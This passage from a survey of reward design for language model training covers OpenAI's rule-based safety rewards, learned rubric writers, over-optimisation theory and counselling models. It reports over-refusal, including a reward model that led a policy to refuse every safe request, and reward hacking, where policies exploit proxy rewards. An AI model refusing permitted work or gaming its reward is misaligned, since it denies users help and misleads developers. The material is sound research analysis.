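The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, checked the grader's mistakes on them, and reworded its prompts to improve it. They then tested graders of four sizes on these responses. Average accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest model to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. These figures may slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, since the researchers had used the same responses to refine the prompts.

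Even the largest grader's accuracy varied by proposition. It was right 98.3% of the time about whether a response states that the model can't comply, but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response is complete and accurate, a judgment that requires knowledge of the subject.

A weak grader worsened rankings most on safe requests. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons for those requests, compared with 1.5% with the largest.

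### Rules compared with human safety labels

For comparison, OpenAI trained another policy with a reward model trained on human safety ratings. Annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months rated four responses to each safety prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the policies' responses to 353 prompts without knowing which policy had produced them.

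| Reward | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human labels never produced unsafe content in this test, but it refused about one safe request in seven. For example, it refused a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the policy trained with rules answered it.

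F1 weights both kinds of error equally. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human labels, despite their lower F1. The rules also score only 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness model alone, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8.

Those two differ more clearly on a harder test, which used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 85.7% of responses as safe for the helpfulness-only policy, 95.2% for the policy trained with rules, and 98.8% for the one trained with human labels.

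This outside classifier matters because OpenAI's own automatic metrics reuse the training propositions. The test prompts were new, and the metrics used yes-or-no verdicts instead of fitted weights, but any grader mistake present in both training and testing would go unnoticed. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added the human evaluation and outside classifiers to address it.

Human labels also did better than rules on refusal style, the quality that the rules describe most precisely. Among the medium-sized policies, 93.8% of hard refusals had the ideal style after training on human labels, compared with 76.7% after training with rules. The annotators' instructions described the same ideal refusal, so this comparison is between two ways of conveying written guidelines.

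### The reward model that taught a policy to refuse everything

The human-labelled reward model in those comparisons was a second attempt. The first one produced a policy that had a perfect safety score because it refused so much, including every safe request in the evaluation set.

The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons. Annotators had instructions to collect varied responses but no guidance on how often to include a bad refusal of a safe request, and only a third of the data for safe requests contained one. Across the data, good refusals outnumbered bad refusals by three to one, so the reward model learned to score refusals highly even when the request was harmless. Safety examples made up only about 1% of its training data, but that was enough to make the policy worse.

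The researchers discovered the problem only after a full run of reinforcement learning. They fixed it by replacing one of the weaker responses to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. A written rule against refusing safe requests doesn't depend on the balance of examples, because it penalises each needless refusal as the policy produces it.

NVIDIA later built such examples into its data from the start. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it paired a helpful response to each safe prompt with a needless refusal and labelled the refusal as worse.

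Rules also needed less human labelling. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the same number used to tune the grader, the resulting policy scored an F1 of 81.5 and almost none of its refusals had the ideal style. They call this a ballpark comparison because different people labelled the two sets.

### What each part of the reward contributes

In a further experiment with the medium-sized policy, OpenAI based the reward for safety prompts on the rules alone instead of the combined score. F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7, and the policy refused slightly more safe requests. The helpfulness model therefore seems to improve results slightly even on prompts that the rules were written for.

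Removing the rules had a larger effect on style. Before reinforcement learning, the developers had trained the policy to imitate ideal responses, and 56.2% of its hard refusals had the ideal style. After reinforcement learning on the helpfulness score alone, that share fell to zero. As with ether0's written reasoning, a behaviour that the reward did not measure got worse during training.

The rules could also make up for a poor reward model. Adding them to the overcautious human-labelled model reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points and raised F1 from 85.7 to 93.9. Adding them to a model trained on outdated safety data raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2.

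This method suits refusals because a short list of propositions describes a good refusal almost completely. Mu and colleagues doubt that the method would transfer easily to subjective tasks such as writing a high-quality essay. For an essay, they suggest combining a rule against slang, for example, with a learned reward model for overall coherence.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a similar linear reward but has the model in training rank the responses. The model also scores each response on the written criteria, and the weights are chosen to reproduce its rankings. This removes the need to write ranking rules, but the weights then reflect the relative importance of the criteria in the model's rankings, which may differ from what the people who wrote the criteria intended.

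Human input still seems useful in writing safety criteria. For 200 training tasks, *RUBAS* compared rubrics that people had revised with rubrics written by three leading models. Both kinds produced broadly similar patterns of scores, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the models' criteria were too permissive or incomplete.

### Reward models that write their own rubrics

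OpenAI's researchers wrote the criteria and had a model apply them. More recent methods train models to both write and apply criteria, using the same kind of comparison data used to train an ordinary reward model.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a pair of 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose the better of two responses. Both models first learn by imitating examples that other models wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards them when the judge's choice matches the preference recorded in the data.

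The two models train alternately, because if both trained at once, each would have to adapt to a model that was still changing. The judge trains first while the rubric writer stays fixed, then the rubric writer trains against the improved judge. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ten tests of preference prediction from 74.8% to 72.4%. The judge also receives a reward for addressing every criterion before it decides, and removing this reward lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

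In one test case, a user describes the harm that wars cause and asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict, and the other says a thumb war is a harmless pastime. Rubric-ARM's rubric begins with a "hard rule" that the response must address whether a thumb war is violent, followed by less strict principles such as balance and a respectful tone. The first response breaks the hard rule, so its judge picks the second. A competing judge model without a rubric picks the first.

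Rubric-ARM's judge compares responses in pairs, but GRPO needs a score for each one. During training, the policy produces one reference response to each prompt, and the judge compares every other response with it, once in each order. A response gets 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it loses both.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, score each response separately with a weighted average of verdicts, like the rubric rewards described earlier. To avoid frequent ties, the method replaces each yes or no with

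d = P(true) − P(false)

where the two probabilities come from the judge's verdict. If the judge is 90% sure that a response meets one criterion and 60% sure that it meets another, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the reward is 0.5, while plain yes-or-no verdicts would give 1.

The preference data contains no scores for individual responses, so training has to create its own targets. The judge gets a reward when it scores the preferred response above its average score for the other response, or scores the other response below its average for the preferred one. The rubric writer gets a reward when its rubric ranks the two responses correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

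The evidence that the probabilities break ties sensibly is mixed. They broke 98 of 140 ties correctly on one set of comparisons, compared with 63 for random numbers, but 68 of 115 on another, compared with 67 for random numbers. Unlike the random numbers, the probabilities preserved most verdicts that were already correct.

Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1% accuracy on the same ten preference tests, slightly below Rubric-ARM. Most of its improvement came before reinforcement learning. An untrained model of the same size scored 57.3%, training to imitate other models' rubrics and verdicts raised this to 69.3%, and reinforcement learning on preferences added 3.8 points.

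The gains carried over to policy training but were modest. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with each of several rewards, then averaged its scores on tests of instruction-following and general chat. The average rose from 56.1 before training to 63.0 with the conventional learned reward model Skywork, 63.6 with the imitation-only version of Rubric-ARROW, and 65.4 with the full version.

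### What is written and what is learned

A learned rubric looks like one that an expert wrote, but the model that writes it is trained to predict which response people or models preferred. Training never checks whether the criteria are the right reasons for that preference. If the preferred medical answers in a data set also happen to be longer, the rubric writer could be rewarded for "explains several possible causes" even where the better answers were preferred for their clear advice. An expert can at least spot this by reading the rubric, but not from a single score.

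*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem in emotional support. Its rubric writer can rank two replies correctly while giving the most weight to the wrong quality. An extra reward therefore compares the weights with the support strategies in the preferred reply. If that reply mostly comforts the user, comfort should have the highest weight, and no strategy missing from the reply should outweigh one it uses.

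Developers can also optimise only the judge model or only its written instructions. Yu and colleagues start from a given rubric and train the judge model that applies it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged and optimises only a "meta-rubric", the general written instructions that guide it. The optimised instructions remain plain text, so people can read and edit them.

| Method | Criteria | Verdicts | Combination |
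|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | People write them | A model with hand-tuned prompts | Weights fitted to an order that written rules determine, then added to a learned score |
| Yu and colleagues | Given in advance | A trained model, with programs for definite answers | A written formula |
| Xu and colleagues | A trained model writes them | A trained judge | The judge's overall choice between two responses |
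| Jiang and colleagues | A trained model writes them | A trained judge | An average with preset weights |

Learned rubrics can beat some hand-written ones. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's preferences between research reports to train a model to write rubrics, then used its rubrics to train a research agent. That agent did better than agents trained with rubrics from GPT-5 or with general criteria that people had written. Because the human criteria were the same for every question and the learned rubrics were specific to each one, the result doesn't show how learned rubrics would compare with an expert's rubric for the same question.

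### How developers mix rewards now

Companies describe their rewards only in part, as Shan and Shao point out, but several technical reports from 2026 explain which kind of reward is used for which task. In most of them, programs score answers that are easy to check, and a judge or reward model scores the rest.

The Chinese company Z.ai combines three kinds of reward in the general training stage of *GLM-5* (2026). Written rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Learned "outcome" reward models give steady scores efficiently, but the policy can exploit them through superficial patterns. Generative reward models, which judge in text, are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Z.ai also includes responses by human experts as examples of good style, because training on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

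*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops conventional reward models that output a single number. Rules and test cases score the easily checked tasks, and a generative reward model scores the rest using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and makes scoring very robust. A policy that judges its own work could overlook its own mistakes, so it would be useful to check whether outside experts agree with its judgments.

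StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's original combination. A generative reward model trained on preferences compares each open-ended response with a fixed reference, but written conditions can override the result by giving zero to a response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. A separate judge grades research reports by marking each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. In science and mathematics, StepFun found that checking answers with a model gave results 2.0% better on average than checking them with a standard program.

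NVIDIA also adjusts learned scores with hand-written rules. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and formulas then correct the scores for length and give concise, good responses a bonus. The safety training for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) relies on a written policy much like OpenAI's, with separate response modes for refusing briefly, offering support such as a helpline, and answering only the harmless part of a request.

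Alibaba's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent's actions, gives a judge's five-part rubric score nine times the weight of a program's verdict. The developers credit the program with limiting reward hacking. By contrast, JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only programs, to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. This works only because JetBrains limited its reinforcement learning data to prompts with answers that a program can check.

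Few of these reports compare different mixtures, but an experiment in *RLAR* suggests how much the choice can matter. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, translation and conversation together. With one conventional reward model for all four, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 60.5 to 11.3.

In their own system, an agent chooses the reward for each prompt. The agent can pick a scorer it already has, download a specialised reward model or write a checking program, which must pass a test before use. This raised Llama's average score across all tasks from 37.8 to 41.7. A mixture that the researchers designed by hand, with exact matching for mathematics and unit tests for code, lowered Llama's average to 33.6 but raised Qwen3-8B's from 29.1 to 44.4.

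Developers can also buy tasks and criteria from specialists. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports on training an NVIDIA model separately on five sets of expert-built tasks from the data company Surge AI, including software engineering, reading professional charts and reasoning about business documents. Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points across all 12 main benchmarks, four of which Surge AI had built. The comparison was with the model before this training, so the gains show the combined value of the tasks and rewards, not the value of any one kind of reward.

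## Hand-written rewards compared with learned reward models

Supporters of hand-written rewards argue that experts can read and correct them, that they need few labels, that developers can change them without relabelling old data, and that they hold up better under heavy optimisation. Supporters of learned reward models argue that these models capture qualities nobody wrote down, improve with more data, and suit questions of taste and style.

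A controlled test would vary only the reward and keep the experts, the judge and the policy the same. Published comparisons rarely do this, and most use a strong language model in place of experts.

### Reading and changing the reward

Adding one sentence can sometimes repair a written reward. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned each user's instruction into a checklist of weighted yes-or-no requirements, and training favoured responses with higher scores. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this, without relabelling any data, by adding one requirement to every checklist at the maximum weight: the response must address the request directly, contain no off-topic material and use a suitable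 tone.

A learned reward model takes longer to repair than a hand-written reward. A policy trained with OpenAI's first safety reward model refused every safe request, so OpenAI had to change the comparisons and retrain.

But reading a criterion doesn't show how much it affects training. Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of their model-written medical rubrics and retrained the policy each time. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, the same without the pitfall criteria, and 38.8% without the importance labels. Only cutting the rubrics down to the essential criteria lowered the score, to 34.9%. An expert who carefully adjusted the labels or pitfall criteria in these rubrics might have made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfall criteria were not specific enough, in which case ones written by an expert could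 matter more.

A learned model can reward something that no expert put into words, such as a good teacher's sense of when to stay quiet, but it can also learn a habit that nobody wanted. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that writes a short rubric and then judges by it, and compares this system with conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses, a conventional model with 70 billion parameters was right 95.1% of the time, while the rubric system, with 14 billion, was right 92.8% of the time.

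The order reversed on the hard part of another test, RMBench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The conventional model picked the better response only 44.8% of the time, worse than guessing, while the rubric system did so 83.4% of the time. The conventional model had apparently learned to favour elaborate style. The rubric system had an advantage because it wrote its criteria after seeing both responses, which an expert writing a rubric in advance can't do.

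### Labels, reference answers and computing time

Written rewards need fewer new labels, but they still depend on expert material. To test how much, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several rewards, then scored each resulting model on the physicians' criteria for 1,000 other prompts. In every reinforcement learning run, a judge model gave each response one overall rating, but the information provided to the judge differed between runs.

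| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Rating with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a model-written rubric each improved on the unguided rating by about 8 points, and combining them added about 4 more. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a good answer, even though the test used the same kind of criteria as the physicians' rubrics. An expert who lacks time to write criteria could therefore supply a good answer instead, at least where one answer covers most of what matters.

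The main experiment used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Compared with a judge's unguided ratings, rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The gains over a judge's ratings made with a reference answer were small. The experiment included no reward model trained on comparisons, so it can't show that rubrics beat one.

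Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim about saving labels. They trained their rubric writer on 3,000 preference pairs and gave its rubrics to an 8-billion-parameter judge without training the judge further. The judge averaged 85.8% on three tests of preference prediction, compared with 81.4% for the 70-billion-parameter conventional model. However, the method saves new labels by relying on earlier training. A 235-billion-parameter model produced the example rubrics, and the judge had already been trained extensively.

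It can also shift the cost from labelling to computing. Viswanathan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge to score each checklist requirement 25 times, then averaged the scores. Grading responses to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using only five scores per requirement cut the time by 55% and kept much of the benefit, though results were less consistent on difficult, ambiguous instructions.

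### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of over-optimisation. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained proxy reward models on preference labels from the gold model, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model.

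Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the formula for this curve as

R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its data set. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The gold score peaks at a gain of about 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7.4. It is back to where it started when the divergence reaches about 55. For any positive a and b, the formula puts the complete loss of the gain at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

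Using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The problem therefore persists without a reward model, because the policy can still exploit gaps in the comparisons.

More comparisons should help, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out by how much. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can improve average quality by at most

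σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among them, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows.

If K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 38%. The formula also suggests that K, the optimisation budget, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

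Aouad and colleagues then trained real reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Learned reward models improve with data, but with steeply diminishing returns. The ceiling applies to information from comparisons. By contrast, a pharmacist who writes "never combine these two drugs" gives information about every response that mentions them, which might take many comparisons to teach.

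DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. It said it avoided neural reward models for this because they may be open to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. It still used learned reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness. This choice is good evidence about mathematics and code, but it offers little guidance for a field like medicine, where the alternative to a learned reward model is usually a rubric and a judge model.

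### Why errors among the best responses matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which errors in a reward cause over-optimisation. Its analysis applies to both hand-written and learned rewards.

They measure a response's true quality by its rank among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A function f converts true quality into the proxy reward. f may rank responses in the wrong order, but the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training finds the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's proxy reward.

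Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is that the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is

( (1/β − 1) · e^(1/β) + 1 ) / ( e^(1/β) − 1 ) − log( β · (e^(1/β) − 1) )

This does not contain f, so a good reward and a bad one move the policy equally far. The second part gives the policy's average true quality, which is also its win rate against the starting model:

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / ( β · (e^(1/β) − 1) )

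Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response whose proxy reward is u. The formula is a weighted average of true quality, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy reward. When β is 0.1, the 10% of responses with the highest proxy rewards get 63% of the weight, and the bottom half get less than 1%.

The formulas give the following win rates for three rewards. One ranks every response correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half.

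| β | KL divergence | All correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Errors in scoring the worse half of responses stop mattering as optimisation increases, because the policy rarely produces those responses. Errors in scoring the better half produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Zhang and colleagues also show that a reward can misjudge most responses and still work almost perfectly at moderate KL divergence, provided it ranks the top 10% correctly.

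The theorem assumes that equally good responses get the same proxy reward. Real rewards break this assumption, for instance when a reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher reward. So the theorem shows where ranking errors are most harmful, but it doesn't cover every kind of error.

The theorem points to a weakness in rubrics that list only basic requirements. Every competent answer gets nearly full marks, so the reward is nearly the same for excellent and adequate answers.

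### Refining a rubric with stronger answers

To make a reward more accurate for high-scoring answers, developers need examples of excellent answers, which the starting model rarely produces. Stronger models can supply these examples, but a reward model trained on them might learn to reward those models' writing habits. A rubric scores only what its criteria describe, so Zhang and colleagues expected it to be less sensitive to such habits.

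In one method, GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for each prompt. A pool of answers from stronger models is scored with this rubric, and GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the criteria to separate them. The process repeats with the new top two.

In one case, a girl had chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met, and a smaller one for other nerves that might be affected. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

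Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 medical prompts with each version of the rubrics. In an appendix, they replaced the rubrics with conventional Bradley-Terry reward models, each trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 also judged the final comparisons between the trained models and Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the starting model.

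| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Learned model, starting model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
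| Learned model, stronger model's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Learned model, both kinds of answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The learned model trained on the starting model's own answers beat the first rubric by 5 points on win rate, though their HealthBench scores were almost equal. A rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone may therefore be no better than a conventional reward model. The fully refined rubric beat all three learned models on both measures. Adding the stronger model's answers raised the learned model's win rate but not its HealthBench score, which suggests that it learned features that GPT-4.1 rates highly but that don't improve the medical content.

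Other differences could also explain part of the rubrics' advantage. A commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, applied the rubrics during training, while the learned reward models were built on a model with 8 billion parameters. The data set was also small. Zhang and colleagues note that others have trained Bradley-Terry models successfully on stronger models' answers, using up to 20 million samples. They argue that specialised fields such as healthcare seldom have that much data, so their result is most relevant to fields where comparisons are scarce.

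Refinement helped in finance too, where the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. It also raised the rubrics' accuracy in choosing between strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. This is consistent with the theorem, but accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain the policy's improvement, because the rubrics refined with four pairs from a single model were slightly more accurate on them, at 49.2%, yet produced a weaker policy.

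Writing a reward by hand doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation, and a weak rubric can fail as fast as a weak reward model. In longer training runs with the first rubrics, or rubrics refined only once, performance peaked early and then fell quickly. The fully refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found an even earlier decline in appropriateness under a weighted sum of written criteria.

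### Following instructions and pleasing readers

Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklists with two leading learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. They took instructions from real conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write two responses to each. The researchers then used each reward to pick the better response, and kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences. They trained the policy on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model during training.

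The first three tests in the table measure whether responses follow detailed instructions. The last two measure how often a judge model prefers the response over a reference model's, with corrections for style or length.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without a checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
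| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on all three tests of instruction-following, though only slightly on two. The same 72-billion-parameter judge did much worse without a checklist, so the judge's size doesn't explain the result. The largest gains were for constraints on content, such as asking for an economic forecast that considers inflation. A checklist requires the response to cover each part of the request, while an overall score can be high even when one part is missing.

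Skywork did best on both tests of general conversation. On AlpacaEval, it beat the checklist by 4.4 points after correction for length and by 8.6 before. These tests measure which response a reader would prefer, so they support the view that learned models suit taste and style. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since checklists did better on explicit instructions and one of the two learned models did better on conversation.

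The learned models were also better at predicting preferences. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, Skywork chose the preferred response 98.1% of the time and the checklist 88.5%. On the safety part, Skywork did so 93.0% of the time and the checklist 71.4%, though Viswanathan and colleagues state that they did not design their method to replace safety training. Yet training with Skywork made the policy worse on two of the three instruction tests. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to usefulness in training, as it was for the mathematics verifiers.

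All of these policies learned from a fixed set of responses, so the experiment doesn't show which reward would stay reliable for longer if the policy kept producing new responses that exploited it.

In OpenAI's safety experiments, learning from human labels also produced more refusals in the ideal style than written rules did.

### Counselling by both routes

Counsellors must use an appropriate tone, which is hard to specify, and fulfil safety duties, which are easier to write down. Researchers have trained counselling models with both hand-written and learned rewards.

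Existing reward models transfer poorly to counselling. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 118 six-session courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The test pairs the counsellor's original reply with a model's reply, written to include a subtle fault that clients have complained about, such as not listening. Three CBT practitioners chose the original in 86%, 92% and 94% of a sample of 200 pairs. But the test revealed weaknesses in leading reward models that earlier benchmarks, which used shorter conversations, had not.

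One option is to train a reward model specifically for counselling. In *PsychePass*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models counsel 100 simulated clients and compete in a tournament. DeepSeek-R1 compared the models on 12 dimensions, including empathy, memory, ethics and crisis handling. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the results with the Bradley-Terry formula and used it to train another model of the same size.

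People still chose the dimensions, so this reward is partly hand-written. The reward model learned what counts as better on each dimension from DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. In comparisons between two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 agreed only moderately with two professional counsellors (kappa of about 0.57), while the counsellors agreed closely with each other (0.85).

With 100 new simulated clients, the trained model beat the original in 59.5% of comparisons and lost in 26.0%. Its win rate for empathy rose from 31% to 82%, but it got worse at crisis handling, suggestions and ethics. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a decline in direct advice and consider the model still effective for therapy. This defence is weak for crises, because a client in danger may need direct advice.

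*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written reward based on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess therapists. A judge model scores a whole conversation from 0 to 6 on each of several skills, such as setting an agenda, collaborating with the client and assigning homework. The reward combines nine of these scores and subtracts 0.1 for each of four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe difficulty in daily life.

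This approach needed relatively little labelling. The researchers checked the judge against 993 ratings of 116 conversations by two CBT-trained practitioners. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' ratings, close to the 0.58 between the two practitioners.

The same practitioners rated 40 conversations with a 4-billion-parameter model, 20 from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. An outside clinician who rated a subset of these conversations also saw a large improvement. All the clients were simulated, so neither project shows that real clients would benefit.

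The two projects used different models, clients and measures, so their overall results don't show which reward is better. But *TherapyGym* shows the value of an explicit safety rule. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalties and retrained, the judge found that the policy missed crises in 70% of conversations, compared with 60% before training and 10% with the penalties. Skill scores rose with or without the penalties, so rewarding good therapy did not by itself teach the policy to respond to danger.

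The safety penalty was also easy to adjust because it was a single number, but two of the values the researchers tried, 0.2 and 1.0, made training unstable.

The reward left out two skills on the rating scale, guided discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions) and applying CBT techniques, because the practitioners agreed too little when scoring them. Both skills still improved, and the judge's score for guided discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with a simulated client not seen in training. This is probably because a therapist who collaborates well and focuses on a client's key thoughts is already doing much of what guided discovery requires.

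## What happens when the reward leaves out part of what experts know

*TherapyGym*'s reward left out guided discovery, but the skill improved anyway. Other omissions did harm, as when ether0's written reasoning got worse while its answers improved. In OpenAI's work, ideal refusals disappeared when training rewarded only helpfulness. Whether an omission does harm depends on how the missing quality relates to the rewarded ones and on how strongly training optimizes the reward.

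Some omissions are unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with legal contracts, which can't cover every situation either. Some gaps in contracts are drafting errors. Others exist because a court could not enforce the missing term, or because the parties expect an adjudicator with better information to fill the gap later. Rubrics have similar gaps. A physician writing one may forget a drug interaction, or leave out tone because no verifier scores it reliably. A criterion such as "conveys appropriate urgency" leaves the judge model to interpret "appropriate", much as a contract that requires "reasonable care" leaves a court to interpret "reasonable".

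### Qualities that compete for the same space

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and an AI system with a proxy reward that includes only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is better, but that the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. They also assume the system keeps optimising until the proxy reward is as high as it can go. In a medical answer, the attributes might be accuracy, coverage and clarity, and the limited resource might be the reader's attention.

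Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and raise the proxy reward.

Suppose a model has 12 units of effort to divide among three attributes of a response, a, b and c. The response's true value is ln a + ln b + ln c, and no attribute can fall below 0.1. The proxy reward is ln a + ln b, because the rubric's writers forgot c.

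| a, b, c | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

A policy that starts in the first row improves at first, because a and b were too low. After the even split, each gain in the proxy reward comes with a larger loss of true value than the one before. The last step raises the proxy by 0.16 but cuts the true value by 2.15. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

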